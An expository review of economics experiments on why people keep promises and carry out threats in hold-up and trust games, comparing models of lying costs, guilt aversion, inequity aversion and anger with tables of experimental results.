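A selfish proposer who loses l kronor from breaking their word keeps a promise to offer up to l, and a selfish investor with the same loss carries out a threat to reject anything below l. With selfish players, investment therefore requires l to be at least 60.

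Fairness breaks this symmetry. Suppose a proposer with β below one half has promised P and knows that the investor would accept x_min. Breaking the promise saves P − x_min kronor. Each of these is worth only 1 − 2β to the proposer, because it also puts the proposer further ahead. The proposer keeps the promise as long as (1 − 2β)(P − x_min) is no larger than l, so

largest credible promise = x_min + l/(1 − 2β),

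up to a maximum of 80, since nobody in the model wants to offer more than an equal share of the net surplus.

For the investor, each krona is worth more than a krona, because it also reduces the gap by two. Accepting an offer after threatening to reject it costs l, so the inequality for acceptance gains an extra −l on the left-hand side, and

largest credible threat = x_min + l/(1 + 2α).

Inequity aversion thus divides l by a number above one for the investor and by a number below one for the proposer. For example, if the investor has α = 1 and each player's cost of breaking their word is 10 kronor, the investor accepts any offer of at least 33.3 kronor when there are no messages.

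| Message | Largest credible amount, in kronor |
|---|---|
| Investor's threat | 36.7 |
| Promise by a proposer with β = 0 | 43.3 |
| Promise by a proposer with β = 0.25 | 53.3 |
| Promise by a proposer with β = 0.4 | 80 |

The threat gains the investor about 3 kronor. The same reluctance to break one's word raises the credible promise by 20 kronor if β is 0.25. If β is 0.4, it raises the promise to the equal division, although this proposer would have offered only 33.3 without a promise.

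The difference is just as large in how strong the reluctance would have to be. The investor in the example would need an l of 80 to threaten credibly to reject everything below 60. To promise 60 credibly, a selfish proposer would need an l of only 26.7, one with β = 0.25 would need 13.3, and one with β = 0.4 would need about 5.

These calculations assume that the players know each other's preferences, which anonymous students could not. Ellingsen and Johannesson show that the gap between promises and threats remains without that knowledge. They let α vary as in Fehr and Schmidt's table and assume for simplicity that every proposer has β = 0. A proposer who has promised 80 and keeps the promise is left with 20. A proposer who breaks it and offers 33.3 keeps 66.7 if the investor accepts. Nine investors in ten do, so the proposer gets 60 on average, minus l. The promise therefore holds if l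 is at least 40, and everyone can then invest. With threats, nobody invests unless l is at least 60.

### Where the model fits and where it fails

The data support most of the model's predictions that do not depend on what players believe about each other. Without messages, no investor should reject an offer of 50 or more, and none did, although five offers lay between 50 and 75. The model also predicts that about 40 per cent of proposers will offer 80 without any promise, and 29 per cent did.

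The model's main failure is in predicting investment. With Fehr and Schmidt's distribution, nobody should invest when there are no messages, yet 14 of 40 did. Everyone should probably invest after a promise of 80, but five of the twelve who received one did not. Ellingsen and Johannesson suspect that players misjudged how others would behave, but they did not ask investors what they expected. Assuming a larger share of fair proposers would not fix the model either, because those who invested without messages lost almost 13 kronor on average.

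Some investors also rejected higher offers than the model would predict. In the version with investors' messages, one rejected 60 kronor and another rejected 75. The model can explain the first rejection only if breaking a threat is as bad for that person as losing at least 60 kronor, or 80 if their α is 1. Ellingsen and Johannesson wondered whether the second investor had understood the offer.

They also estimated l. Offers averaged 21.43 kronor more when proposers could write than when nobody could. If all the proposers who wrote had made a promise, then in Fehr and Schmidt's distribution the 30 per cent with β = 0 would raise their offers by l, the 30 per cent with β = 0.25 would raise theirs by 2l, and the remaining 40 per cent would offer 80 anyway. The average rise would be 0.9l, so l is about 23.8 kronor, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 3.7 to 44.

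An l of 23.8 is hard to reconcile with the ten kept promises. By the calculation above, a selfish proposer with that l would earn 60 − 23.8, or about 36, by breaking a promise, and only 20 or 30 by keeping it. If three proposers in ten were selfish, the chance that all ten promises were kept would be about 3 per cent. Either l varies widely from person to person, or selfish proposers tended not to make promises.

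The estimates of α and β rest on equally few decisions. Ellingsen and Johannesson find that about 20 per cent of proposers did not mind being ahead and about 30 per cent had a β of at least one half, not far from Fehr and Schmidt's table. They have so few data on α that the estimated share of people at 4 or above drops from 20 per cent to 2 per cent when they leave out the version with investors' messages.

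The versions also differed in the fee for taking part. Students in the version without messages received 100 kronor, while the others received 60 because they played during seminar time and needed less compensation for turning up. An investor who rejects an offer goes home with nothing if the fee is 60, but with 40 if it is 100. The lower fee ought to discourage investment, so it probably does not explain why investment rose in the versions with messages. Still, Ellingsen and Johannesson place more trust in comparisons between the two versions with messages than in comparisons with the version that had none.

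### Threats when rejection leaves both with nothing

Five challenged threats are too few to show how often people carry out threats in general. In *Threats* (2019), Dufwenberg, Li and Smith point out how little data there is and describe earlier experiments in which threats were more effective. In plain ultimatum games, Croson and colleagues found in 2003 that responders who threatened to reject low offers received higher offers and were more likely to reject low ones. Rankin, also in 2003, found that responders rejected more often when they could first request an amount.

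The model offers a possible explanation. In a plain ultimatum game, rejection leaves both players with nothing, so a responder who dislikes being behind has a reason to carry out the threat. In the hold-up game, rejection leaves the investor 60 kronor behind, so the same dislike gives the investor a reason to back down.

A much larger experiment points the same way. In *Credible Threats*, Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025) had 294 participants play 20 rounds, each with a new partner and 20 dollars to divide. One player could leave the other with the larger part or take 10 dollars more, leaving the other with between 1 and 5 dollars. The second player could then accept this or destroy the whole amount. In half of the sessions, the second player could send a message, in some rounds at the start and in others only after a first attempt to take more.

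Slightly more than half of the messages were threats. Senders carried out 119 (43 per cent) of the 276 threats that failed to stop the grab, while players who had sent no threat punished a grab 20 per cent of the time. Threats also worked as a deterrent. When the message came at the start, 66 per cent of first movers left the larger part to the other player after a threat, compared with 46 per cent after a message without one.

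Dufwenberg and colleagues attribute this to anger. People who have made a threat expect the other player to comply, and when the other player doesn't, they become frustrated and willing to pay for revenge. Alternatively, the people who threatened may simply have been those who would have punished anyway. Consistent with this, threateners said in a survey that they were more willing to punish unfair offers, and the overall rate of punishment after a grab was 30 per cent with and without messages. However, players who could write messages reported more often, before anyone had moved, that they planned to punish.

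The American players carried out about two in five of their threats, while the investors in Stockholm carried out about one in five. The Americans had to give up only a few dollars to carry out a threat, and they had no sunk cost that would leave them with a loss. An experiment would have to vary these two differences one at a time to show which matters more. Ellingsen and Johannesson proposed a related test in which the stronger party makes threats and the weaker party makes promises, as a kidnapper and a hostage would.

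### Did the promises change what proposers did?

Proposers who were going to offer 80 anyway may be more willing to promise it. All ten promises would then be kept even if nobody minded breaking their word. *Why do promises affect trustworthiness, or do they?* reports some evidence of this kind of sorting in a trust game. Recipients who wrote a promise were more trustworthy than those who did not, even when the experimenters never delivered the message. But when the experimenters restricted messages so that nobody could make a promise, average cooperation did not fall. The paper concludes that cooperative people make more promises, and that promising itself does not increase cooperation.

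Sorting can explain why the promises in Stockholm were reliable, but it explains the rise in the average offer less well. The students in the three versions came from the same cohort, so about the same share of them should have been generous. If promises only revealed who was generous, offers should have averaged about 49 kronor with or without messages, unless investors could identify the generous proposers from their messages. Investors did invest slightly more often after an explicit promise, but not nearly often enough to raise the average by 21 kronor. But with only 14 offers in one group and 16 in the other, chance could account for a good part of the rise.

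Larger experiments on lying suggest that making a promise has some effect of its own. In *Making a promise increases the moral cost of lying*, 7,200 people from representative samples in Norway and the United States could lie about a private guess for a chance to win 100 dollars, with no risk of being caught. About a quarter were willing to lie. Making a promise reduced dishonesty by 7 percentage points, a relative reduction of about a quarter.

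That effect is much smaller than the difference between the ten promises, all of which were kept, and the selfish offers in the version without messages. A promise to a particular person who has paid 60 kronor because of it may weigh more than a general promise to be honest. Lundquist (2009), in *The Aversion to Lying*, found that people are more reluctant to lie when the lie is bigger or when they have promised more firmly, and that messages in people's own words led to the fewest lies. If that holds here, l is not the fixed amount that the model assumes. A proposer who breaks a promise of 80 by offering 70 would suffer less than one who offers 10, and so could choose to break the promise only slightly.

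## Why promises are kept: Charness and Dufwenberg, Vanberg and their successors

In Ellingsen and Johannesson's game, all ten proposers whose explicit promises attracted an investment kept them. Their model explains this by assuming that people have a fixed aversion to breaking their word. But a proposer who has promised 80 kronor also knows that the investor is now counting on it, and may pay to avoid letting the investor down. The two motives are hard to tell apart because the people who have made promises are usually also the people whose partners expect the most.

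### Two ways a promise could bind

Let m be the money a player ends up with. With Ellingsen and Johannesson's cost l of breaking one's word, and leaving fairness aside, the player's utility is

U = m − l after breaking a promise, and U = m otherwise.

Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, proposed a different motive, guilt aversion, which is a dislike of giving others less than one thinks they expect. If the other player receives x, and the first player thinks they expected E, then

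U = m − γ · max(E − x, 0),

where γ measures how much guilt the player feels for each dollar of disappointment. The promise does not appear in this formula. It matters only if it raises E, which is a second-order belief, meaning a belief about what someone else believes.

| What changes | If breaking one's word is costly | If people are guilt-averse |
|---|---|---|
| The other player expects more, after the same promise | No effect | More generosity |
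| The other player expects the same, but because of a stranger's promise | Less generosity | No effect |
| The other player expects more, and nobody has promised anything | No effect | More generosity |

Charness and Dufwenberg also mention poker, where players expect each other to bluff, so a bluff disappoints nobody and causes no guilt. But someone with a fixed cost of lying would suffer from every bluff.

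The same person could have both motives, or neither, if generous people simply make more promises.

### A game with a hidden action

Charness and Dufwenberg ran their experiment with students in Santa Barbara. An investor chooses In or Out. If the investor chooses In, the partner decides whether to roll a die, which costs the partner $4 and earns the investor $10 on average.

| What happens | Investor's earnings | Partner's earnings |
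|---|---|---|
| Out | $5 | $5 |
| In, and the partner does not roll | $0 | $14 |
| In, and the partner rolls a 1 | $0 | $10 |
| In, and the partner rolls 2 to 6 | $12 | $10 |

In this trust game, the die hides the partner's action, because an investor who gets nothing cannot tell whether the partner rolled. The prediction for self-interested players is again no investment.

Suppose the partner thinks the investor expects a roll with probability τ, and so expects to receive 10τ dollars. A guilt-averse partner gets 10 from rolling and 14 − 10γτ from not rolling, so they roll if γτ is above 0.4. A promise that raises τ from 0.5 to 0.7 would change the decision of partners whose γ lies between about 0.57 and 0.8. If partners instead have a fixed dislike of breaking their word, equivalent to losing l dollars, those who have promised to roll do so if l is above $4, whatever τ is.

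In some sessions the partner could first write the investor a free-form message, and in others the investor could write one. Charness and Dufwenberg also ran a version in which both players received $7 after Out, which makes investing less attractive. Each row of the table covers 42 to 49 pairs. Every partner made a decision, but it counted only if the investor had chosen In.

| | Investors choosing In | Partners choosing to roll | Pairs doing both |
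|---|---|---|---|
| Out pays $5, no messages | 56% | 44% | 20% |
| Out pays $5, partner writes | 74% | 67% | 50% |
| Out pays $5, investor writes | 67% | 39% | 26% |
| Out pays $7, no messages | 23% | 25% | 8% |
| Out pays $7, partner writes | 47% | 49% | 31% |

Messages from partners significantly raised both investment and cooperation, while messages from investors had no significant effect. Most of the benefit came from explicit promises. In the $7 version, 20 of the 24 partners who promised to roll did, compared with 4 of the 25 who made no promise. Investing therefore returned about $8.30 on average after a promise and $1.60 without one.

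After the players had chosen, investors guessed what share of partners had rolled, and partners guessed what the investors who had chosen In had answered on average. A guess within five percentage points earned $5. In every version, partners who rolled thought investors expected more of them. When partners could write and Out paid $5, those who rolled guessed 73 per cent on average, and those who did not guessed 45 per cent.

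Charness and Dufwenberg took this as support for guilt aversion. They point out that inequity aversion alone cannot explain why messages matter, and that reciprocity would have the opposite effect. An investor who believes a promise expects to gain from choosing In, which makes the choice less kind and gives the partner less reason to return the favour.

The difference in measured beliefs seems too small to explain the effect of promises, though. In the $7 version, partners who had promised rolled at a rate 67 percentage points higher than those who had not, but their average guess was only 9 points higher (60 per cent against 51).

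Partners' intentions may also shape their beliefs, rather than the reverse. People tend to assume that others think as they do, which psychologists call the false consensus effect. A partner who already intends to roll may therefore guess that investors expect it. Beliefs and behaviour would then be correlated even if nobody felt any guilt.

### Switching partners after the promise

Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, designed an experiment to separate the effect of having made a promise from the effect of facing someone with high expectations. In each of eight rounds, students in Jena chatted in pairs before they knew their roles. The computer then made one of them the dictator, who faced the same choice as the partner in the game above, with euros instead of dollars. The other player, the recipient, had no decision to make.

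Before the dictators chose, the computer gave half of them a new recipient, who had chatted with someone else. Dictators knew about the switch and could read the new recipient's earlier chat. Recipients did not know whether they had been switched, so those who had received a promise had the same reason to expect a roll either way, and the dictators knew this. Guilt aversion therefore predicts that dictators will treat recipients who were promised a roll the same, whoever made the promise, whereas a dislike of breaking one's word would matter only when the dictator had made the promise.

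Dictators who had made a promise rolled 73 per cent of the time for the person they had promised, and 54 per cent of the time for a recipient who had received a promise from someone else. The difference went the same way in all six sessions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the dictators put the recipients' expectations at 0.80 in the first case and 0.76 in the second, which is not a significant difference. In one of Vanberg's regressions, a difference of 0.04 in this estimate is associated with less than 2 percentage points more rolling, so it cannot explain the 19-point gap.

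Promises made by another dictator also raised dictators' estimates of what recipients expected, but had little effect on behaviour. Among switched dictators who had themselves made a promise, those whose new recipient had received a promise put the recipient's expectations at 0.76 and rolled 54 per cent of the time. Those whose new recipient had received none put them at 0.62 and rolled 52 per cent of the time. Vanberg concluded that people have a preference for keeping promises as such.

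This is good evidence that something other than expectations matters, but weaker evidence that expectations do not matter at all, because Vanberg varied only the expectations that came from other people's promises.

### Changing what the other player expects

Ederer and Stremitzer (2017), in *Promises and expectations*, kept each promise-maker paired with the person who received the promise and varied the chance that the promise-maker could keep it. The 280 students, at the University of California, Los Angeles, played a trust game in which the investor's partner could first send a message. If the investor stayed in, the computer picked either a reliable device, which let the partner give something with probability 5/6, or an unreliable one, which did so with probability 1/6. Both players knew which device had been picked, but only the partner knew whether giving was possible.

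An investor who fully believed a promise of $12 would expect $10 on average with the reliable device and $2 with the unreliable one. With either device, a partner who turned out to be able to give had made the same promise and faced the same choice of giving $0, $3, $6, $9 or $12, at a cost of up to $4.

Partners who had made a promise gave $7.08 on average with the reliable device and $6.48 with the unreliable one, a small but highly significant difference. Those who had sent no message, or a message without a promise, gave about the same with either device. Ederer and Stremitzer conclude that people are conditionally guilt-averse, meaning that they care about disappointing an expectation only if their own promise supports it.

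The effect is modest, given that changing the device could shift the investor's expectations by up to $8. Partners also answered for both devices before they knew which one applied, so some may have felt they were supposed to give different answers. Ederer and Stremitzer cite another experiment that found similar results with separate groups.

Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Promises, Expectations & Causation*, varied promises and beliefs in the same experiment. They repeated Vanberg's design in Rome with 192 students, but told players in some sessions that the chance of a switch of partner was 25 per cent and in others that it was 75 per cent. Recipients who had received a promise expected less when they were likely to face a stranger, and dictators anticipated this. Dictators who stayed with the recipient they had made a promise to estimated that recipient's expectations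 at 0.80 on average when the chance of a switch was low and 0.65 when it was high.

Guilt aversion predicts more rolling in the first group, but 51 per cent of that group rolled, compared with 58 per cent of the second. The researchers found no support for the idea that people keep their own promises because of expectations. The test could easily have missed a small effect, though, because the groups contained 214 and 72 decisions, so the standard error of the difference is about 7 points even if all the decisions were independent. In Ederer and Stremitzer's experiment, the reliable device raised giving by only 5 per cent of the maximum. The two results are compatible if expectations have a weak effect on promise-keeping.

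### Chats and one-way promises

*Promises and Partner-Switch* (Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and Papa, 2021) applied Vanberg's partner switch to Charness and Dufwenberg's original game, where only the partner can write and everyone knows their role from the start. The 226 students, again in Rome, played ten rounds. The table compares how often players who had promised chose to roll in the three experiments that switched partners.

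| Experiment | The other player had their promise | The other player had a stranger's promise | The other player had no promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanberg: chat, 50% chance of a switch | 73% | 54% | 52% |
| Di Bartolomeo and colleagues, 2018: chat, 25% chance | 51% | 47% | 24% |
| Di Bartolomeo and colleagues, 2018: chat, 75% chance | 58% | 28% | 27% |
| Di Bartolomeo and colleagues, 2021: one-way message, 50% chance | 74% | 70% | 59% |

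If people dislike breaking their word, the first figure in each row should be higher than the second. It clearly is in Vanberg's experiment and in the 2018 sessions with a 75 per cent chance of a switch. If people are guilt-averse, the second figure should be higher than the third, because a stranger's promise raises expectations. It is higher in the 2021 experiment and in the 2018 sessions with a 25 per cent chance, although the 24 per cent comes from only 21 decisions.

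The 2021 results are therefore the opposite of Vanberg's. Di Bartolomeo and colleagues suggest that the kind of promise explains the difference. In Vanberg's chat, each player might become the dictator, so the two could make a deal such as "I'll roll if you will". People may feel bound by such a deal whatever the other side expects. A one-way promise involves no such deal and may work mainly by raising the other side's expectations.

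They offer this as speculation, and acknowledge that students in Jena and Rome may follow different norms. The 2018 experiment gives their view some support, since it also took place in Rome, used a chat and found an effect of the dictator's own promise in one condition, though only in the second half of the rounds. In the 60/100 game, the promises went one way, from proposer to investor, so the 2021 experiment is the closer comparison. A fixed disutility from breaking one's word may therefore be the wrong model of the ten kept promises.

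### Do trustworthy people simply promise more?

In *Why do promises affect trustworthiness, or do they?*, Ismayilov and Potters concluded that cooperative people are simply more likely to promise. In their trust game, they replaced half of the messages at random with an empty sheet, and partners whose promises never arrived were still more trustworthy than those who had made none. In an early version of the paper, *Promises as commitments*, they took this as evidence that making a promise commits people. They changed their conclusion after adding a control treatment without promises.

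The 2021 experiment in Rome gives an idea of how large this sorting can be. When partners stayed with the investor they had written to, 74 per cent of those who had promised rolled, against 29 per cent of those who had not, a gap of 45 points. Switched partners had promised nothing to their new investor, but those who had made a promise to their first investor still rolled more often than those who had not. The gap was 39 points if the new investor had received a promise from someone else and 20 points if the new investor had received none. Unless a promise to one person also makes people kinder to the next, sorting explains at least two fifths of the 45-point gap, and possibly most of it.

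Vanberg's data show no such sorting. When the new recipient had received a stranger's promise, 54 per cent of switched dictators rolled, and the rate was the same for those who had made a promise themselves and those who had not. This may be because 79 per cent of Vanberg's players made promises, compared with 47 per cent of partners in the 2021 experiment, and a promise reveals little about the person making it when almost everyone makes one.

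Investors can also ask for a promise. Ismayilov and Potters (2017), in *Elicited vs. voluntary promises*, found that most investors asked when they could, and that nearly all partners then promised. Investors trusted these promises more than volunteered ones, but the partners who made them were no more trustworthy.

But sorting cannot be the whole explanation. It would leave average behaviour unchanged, yet the chance to send messages raised the share who rolled from 44 to 67 per cent in Charness and Dufwenberg's $5 version, and from 51 to 74 per cent in a similar comparison by Vanberg. Sorting also cannot explain why Vanberg's dictators treated the recipients of their own promises better, because the computer chose at random whom to switch. Ismayilov and Potters's control treatment does leave open the possibility that some of the benefit comes from friendly conversation rather than promises.

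Sorting also complicates the theory of conditional guilt aversion. In both Rome experiments, switched players who had made a promise responded to the new partner's expectations, while those who had made none did not. In the 2018 experiment, when the new recipient had received a stranger's promise, a lower chance of a switch raised rolling from 28 to 47 per cent among players who had made a promise, and from 27 to 29 per cent among those who had not. People who dislike disappointing others may also be the ones who make promises. Ederer and Stremitzer acknowledge that the same kind of selection could explain their result, since they did not assign promises at random.

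### Why beliefs are hard to measure

Guilt depends on what one player thinks another expects, and an experimenter can learn this only by asking. Charness and Dufwenberg asked after the decision, when partners may have adjusted their answers to fit what they had just done. In the 2018 experiment, the researchers asked before the switch, which avoids this problem but may prompt players to think about expectations they would otherwise have ignored. Asking then also left the researchers without a measure of what switched dictators believed about their new recipients, so they had to assume that those beliefs moved in the same way.

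The questions measure beliefs only approximately. Charness and Dufwenberg's partners guessed the average expectation of all the investors who had chosen In, although guilt should depend on the expectation of the one investor who had read their message. Vanberg and the Rome researchers used a five-point scale from "certainly" to "certainly not". Measurement errors tend to make the effect of beliefs look weaker than it is, while the false consensus effect makes it look stronger.

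Researchers also cannot assign beliefs at random. They can only change something that influences beliefs, such as the chance of a switch, and that may affect behaviour in other ways. In 2010, Tore Ellingsen and three colleagues instead told players directly what the other person expected, and found almost no relation between expectations and generosity. Ederer and Stremitzer point out that nobody in those games had made a promise, so the result does not show whether expectations matter after a promise.

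### Promises to insiders and outsiders

More recent work suggests that the relationship between the players affects which of the two motives matters more. Charness, Di Bartolomeo and Papa (2024), in *A stranger in a strange land*, randomly assigned players to a red or a blue group and had them play Vanberg's game with the switch. Dictators favoured recipients of their own colour, but exchanging promises reduced or removed the gap. Promises within a group seemed to work through expectations, and promises between groups through a commitment to one's word.

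This might help explain why earlier experiments disagreed, if some groups of students felt closer to each other than others did. The evidence is tentative because the researchers did not register their hypotheses in advance and added some of them during peer review.

### What the investor gave up

In a hold-up game, a broken promise disappoints the investor and also leaves them worse off than if they had never relied on it. Sengupta and Vanberg (2022), in *Promise keeping and reliance damage*, tested whether this loss affects promise keeping. An investor who stays out receives either €3 or €7, depending on a coin toss made after the decision. If the investor goes in, the partner learns the result of the toss and then either divides €17 almost equally, giving the investor €9, or keeps €14 and leaves the investor €3.

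A broken promise costs the investor €4 compared with staying out if the toss gives €7, and nothing if it gives €3. The investor did not know the result when choosing, so the result cannot affect what the investor expects or how kind the investment looks. Guilt aversion, reciprocity and a fixed dislike of breaking one's word therefore all predict no difference between the two cases.

Sengupta and Vanberg (2020) studied partners who could send messages in *Promises and Opportunity Cost*, an earlier version of the paper. If the investor would later learn how the toss had turned out, these partners chose the fair division more often when the investor had given up €7. Otherwise, the amount given up made no difference. Partners apparently wanted to avoid causing regret, or the anger that a broken promise can provoke.

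If this holds more generally, promises should protect investors best where the investment is large and both sides know its cost. But it could also lead people to invest too much. *Norm-Based Enforcement of Promises* (Stone and Stremitzer, 2019) recounts an earlier experiment in which people were more likely to keep a promise when the other player had invested more in reliance on it. Investors responded by overinvesting, to make it harder for the partner to back out. The overinvestment disappeared when a partner who broke the promise had to pay damages, because investors no longer needed to rely on the partner's conscience.

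## Punishing those who take too much: experiments by Dufwenberg and co-authors

Most of the investors in Stockholm who threatened to reject a low offer backed down when they received one. A proposer may fear an investor's anger even without a written threat, but only if the investor can do some damage.

Dufwenberg, Smith and Van Essen, in *Hold-Up* (2013), use the example of an artist and a tutor who each agree to do a job for $5,000. The job takes $2,000 worth of their time and is worth $8,000 to the client. The agreement depends on something vague, such as whether the portrait is beautiful, so neither could enforce it in court. After the work, the client pretends to be disappointed and offers $1,000. The artist can refuse and destroy the portrait, which costs the artist $1,000 and the client $7,000. The tutor can refuse too, but the student has already had the lessons and keeps the whole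 $8,000 benefit.

The two cases differ in who controls the product. Grossman and Hart use the term "residual right of control" for the right to make decisions about an asset that the contract doesn't cover. The artist holds that right until the sale, whereas the tutor gives it up by teaching. The law can also determine who holds it. A plumber who installs new pipes is in the artist's position if the law lets plumbers rip them out in a dispute over the price, and in the tutor's position if it doesn't.

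### Two games that differ in one number

Dufwenberg and colleagues turned the two cases into games with small stakes. The investor either stays out or invests. After an investment, the partner either shares or takes, and if the partner takes, the investor either accepts what is left or refuses it.

| What happens | Investor's earnings | Partner's earnings, investor in control | Partner's earnings, partner in control |
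|---|---|---|---|
| Investor stays out | $2 | $2 | $2 |
| Partner shares | $5 | $5 | $5 |
| Partner takes, investor accepts | $1 | $9 | $9 |
| Partner takes, investor refuses | $0 | $2 | $10 |

Self-interested players are predicted not to invest in either game. If the two sides bargained as equals, control would matter even to selfish players, because it determines what each gets without a deal. The experimenters ruled this out by letting the partner make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, so any difference between the games must come from motives other than self-interest.

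The motive they had in mind is reciprocity to intentions. In a model that Dufwenberg had developed with Georg Kirchsteiger, people care about what others meant to do to them as well as about what they receive. The 2013 version keeps only the negative half, in which people repay unkindness but don't reward kindness:

U = m + ρ · κ · min(λ, 0).

Here m is the player's own money and ρ is how much they care about getting even. κ is the player's kindness to the other, measured as the money the other gets minus the midpoint between the most and the least the player could have given them. λ is how kind the player believes the other has been, measured the same way. When λ is negative, the player gains from making κ negative too.

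Suppose the partner takes, even though they expect the investor to refuse. Given that expectation, sharing would have given the investor $5 and taking gives nothing, so λ is 0 − 2.5 = −2.5. If the investor is in control, refusing leaves the partner with $2 instead of $9, which lowers κ by 7. Refusing costs the investor $1 but brings 7 × 2.5 × ρ = 17.5ρ in satisfaction, so it is worthwhile if ρ is above about 0.057. If the partner is in control, refusing would raise the partner's earnings from $9 to $10, so even a very vengeful investor accepts.

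When a vengeful investor has control, the partner earns $5 by sharing but $2 by taking. The investor can then invest safely, and a change that only lowers one of the partner's possible payoffs makes both players richer.

The model also allows an equilibrium in which the investor doesn't invest. The partner may see the investor's readiness to punish as hostile and take in order to hurt the investor first, so an investor who expects this stays out. By the same arithmetic, the partner would have to give up $3 to take $5 from the investor, which requires a ρ of about 0.17, three times what the investor needs.

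### What control changed

Sixty students at the University of Arizona took part, half in each game. They played five rounds in fixed roles, with a randomly chosen anonymous partner each time. The earnings in the table follow from the counts of choices.

| | Partner in control | Investor in control |
|---|---|---|
| Investors who invested | 30 of 75 (40%) | 57 of 75 (76%) |
| Partners who then took | 27 of 30 (90%) | 37 of 57 (65%) |
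| Investors who then refused | 0 of 27 | 14 of 37 (38%) |
| Average earnings of those who invested | $1.40 | $2.16 |
| Average earnings per pair, all rounds | $6.40 | $7.07 |

Yang reports that hold-up fell from 100 to 50 per cent, but the counts in the original paper show a fall from 90 to 65 per cent. All three differences in behaviour are still significant when each session counts as a single observation.

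When investors had control, investing earned them about as much as staying out, which paid $2. Partners who took from these investors still earned more on average than those who shared, $6.35 compared with $5. For sharing to pay better, more than four investors in seven would have had to refuse, and only 14 of 37 did. Partners who shared may have overestimated the danger of refusal, disliked the risk, or had other reasons. But kindness alone cannot explain why sharing was more than three times as common when the investor had control, since partners had the same chance to be kind in both games.

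The experiment is less informative about why investors refused, because inequity aversion also predicts the pattern. An investor who accepts $1 ends up $8 behind the partner. An investor who refuses ends up only $2 behind if the investor is in control, but $10 behind if the partner is. With Fehr and Schmidt's utility function, the investor in control refuses if α is above one sixth. The Arizona data thus fit vengeance, but they don't show that intentions matter beyond the final payoffs.

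Each group also had only three investors and three partners, so over five rounds every investor met at least one partner more than once. Players could not recognise each other, but a partner who took too much could still expect to suffer in later rounds as investors in the group became less trusting.

### Anger as a dashed expectation

Refusal may also depend on what the investor was led to expect. Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025), in *Promises and Punishment*, apply a model in which people become angry when they are frustrated, and frustrated when they receive less than they expected. In this model, people keep promises to avoid an angry reaction from those who believed them, whereas under guilt aversion they do so to avoid feeling guilty.

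A player's frustration at some point in the game is

F = max(money expected at the start − most the player can still expect, 0),

and the utility of an action is

U = m − θ · F · (the other player's money).

θ is the player's sensitivity to anger. Someone who is not frustrated cares only about their own money, however lopsided the outcome. Someone who is frustrated counts each dollar the other player gets as a loss, and the loss per dollar grows with the frustration.

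The game has the same structure as the Arizona game with the investor in control. The investor can keep $5, in which case the partner also gets $5, or invest it, which creates $20. The partner can then share, giving the investor a, or take, leaving the investor b. If the partner takes, the investor can accept b or reject it, and rejecting leaves both with nothing. The partner is never frustrated when they move, because their best outcome is still available, so only the investor's anger matters.

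| With a = 12 and b = 2 | Investor's earnings | Partner's earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Investor stays out | $5 | $5 |
| Partner shares | $12 | $8 |
| Partner takes, investor accepts | $2 | $18 |
| Partner takes, investor rejects | $0 | $0 |

The first case is an investor who expected the partner to take, and so planned to stay out and get $5. If they invest after all and the partner takes, the most they can get is $2, so their frustration is 3. Accepting is worth 2 − θ × 3 × 18, or 2 − 54θ, and rejecting is worth 0, so they accept if θ is below 2/54, about 0.037. In that case the partner can take without being rejected, and the investor is right to stay out.

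An investor who expects the partner to share expects to get $12. If the partner takes instead, the investor's frustration is 10, and accepting is worth 2 − 180θ. The investor rejects if θ is above 2/180, about 0.011. In that case the partner prefers the $8 from sharing to getting nothing, so the investor is right to invest.

In general, the inefficient equilibrium, in which nobody invests, exists if

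θ < b / ((5 − b)(20 − b)),

and the efficient one exists if

θ > b / ((a − b)(20 − b)).

With a = 12 and b = 2, an investor whose θ lies between 0.011 and 0.037 can be in either equilibrium, accepting the $2 or throwing it away depending on what they expected.

A promise can move the players from one to the other. An investor with θ = 0.02 who thinks the partner will share with a probability of 40 per cent, and who plans to accept whatever happens, expects 0.4 × 12 + 0.6 × 2 = $6. If the partner takes, the investor's frustration is 4 and accepting is worth 2 − 0.02 × 4 × 18 = 0.56, so they accept. If a promise raises the probability to 70 per cent and the investor now plans to reject when the partner takes, they expect 0.7 × 12 = $8.40. Their frustration if the partner takes is then 6.4 and accepting is worth about −0.3, so they reject. A partner who understands this has a selfish reason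 to keep the promise, because taking pays better than sharing only if the chance of rejection is below 10/18, or 56 per cent.

### Two hundred players and twenty rounds

The experimenters tested this with 200 participants at Virginia Tech. Participants kept one role for 20 rounds, met a random anonymous partner each time, and were paid for one round drawn at random. The payoffs changed from round to round, with b ranging from $1 to $5 and a either $4 or $10 higher than b. In ten rounds the partner could first send the investor a message of up to 140 characters, and in the other ten messages were not allowed. About half of the sessions began with the message rounds.

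Investors invested in 1,542 of 2,000 rounds (77.1 per cent). Partners shared in 1,068 of those (69.3 per cent) and took in the other 474, and investors rejected 179 of those 474 outcomes. Self-interested players who expected others to be self-interested too would have invested in at most a fifth of the rounds, those where b was $5 and an investor could not lose money by investing.

With messages, the share of rounds that ended in investment and sharing rose from 46.7 to 60.1 per cent. Investors' average earnings rose from $6.40 to $7.07. Partners' earnings rose too, from $9.03 to $9.34, but not significantly. These averages probably understate the effect, because groups that began with messages kept sharing at the same rate after the messages stopped. In the first ten rounds, 59 per cent of pairs with messages ended in investment and sharing, compared with 35 per cent of pairs without them.

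The experimenters classified 320 of the 1,000 messages as promises to share.

| | After a promise | After another message |
|---|---|---|
| Investors who invested | 298 of 320 (93%) | 507 of 680 (75%) |
| Partners who then shared | 283 of 298 (95%) | 318 of 507 (63%) |
| Investors who rejected a taking | 10 of 15 (67%) | 72 of 189 (38%) |

The result in each row is in the direction the anger model predicts. The experimenters also asked investors, before and after they read the message, how likely they thought the partner was to share and how likely they themselves were to reject if the partner took. Promises raised both estimates, while other messages changed neither.

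### How firm the link to anger is

The theory requires that a promise raise the investor's expectation, that the higher expectation make rejection more likely, and that the partner foresee this. The evidence is strong for the first step but thinner for the second.

*Promises and Punishment*, an earlier draft by Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2021), reported a simple correlation of 0.22 between investors' belief that the partner would share and their decision to reject. The 2025 version runs regressions that take account of the payoffs. An investor whose belief was ten percentage points higher was about 2.5 points more likely to reject. The effect loses significance once the regression allows for differences between participants or between sessions. Trusting people may therefore be readier to punish, even if no individual punishes more when they expected more.

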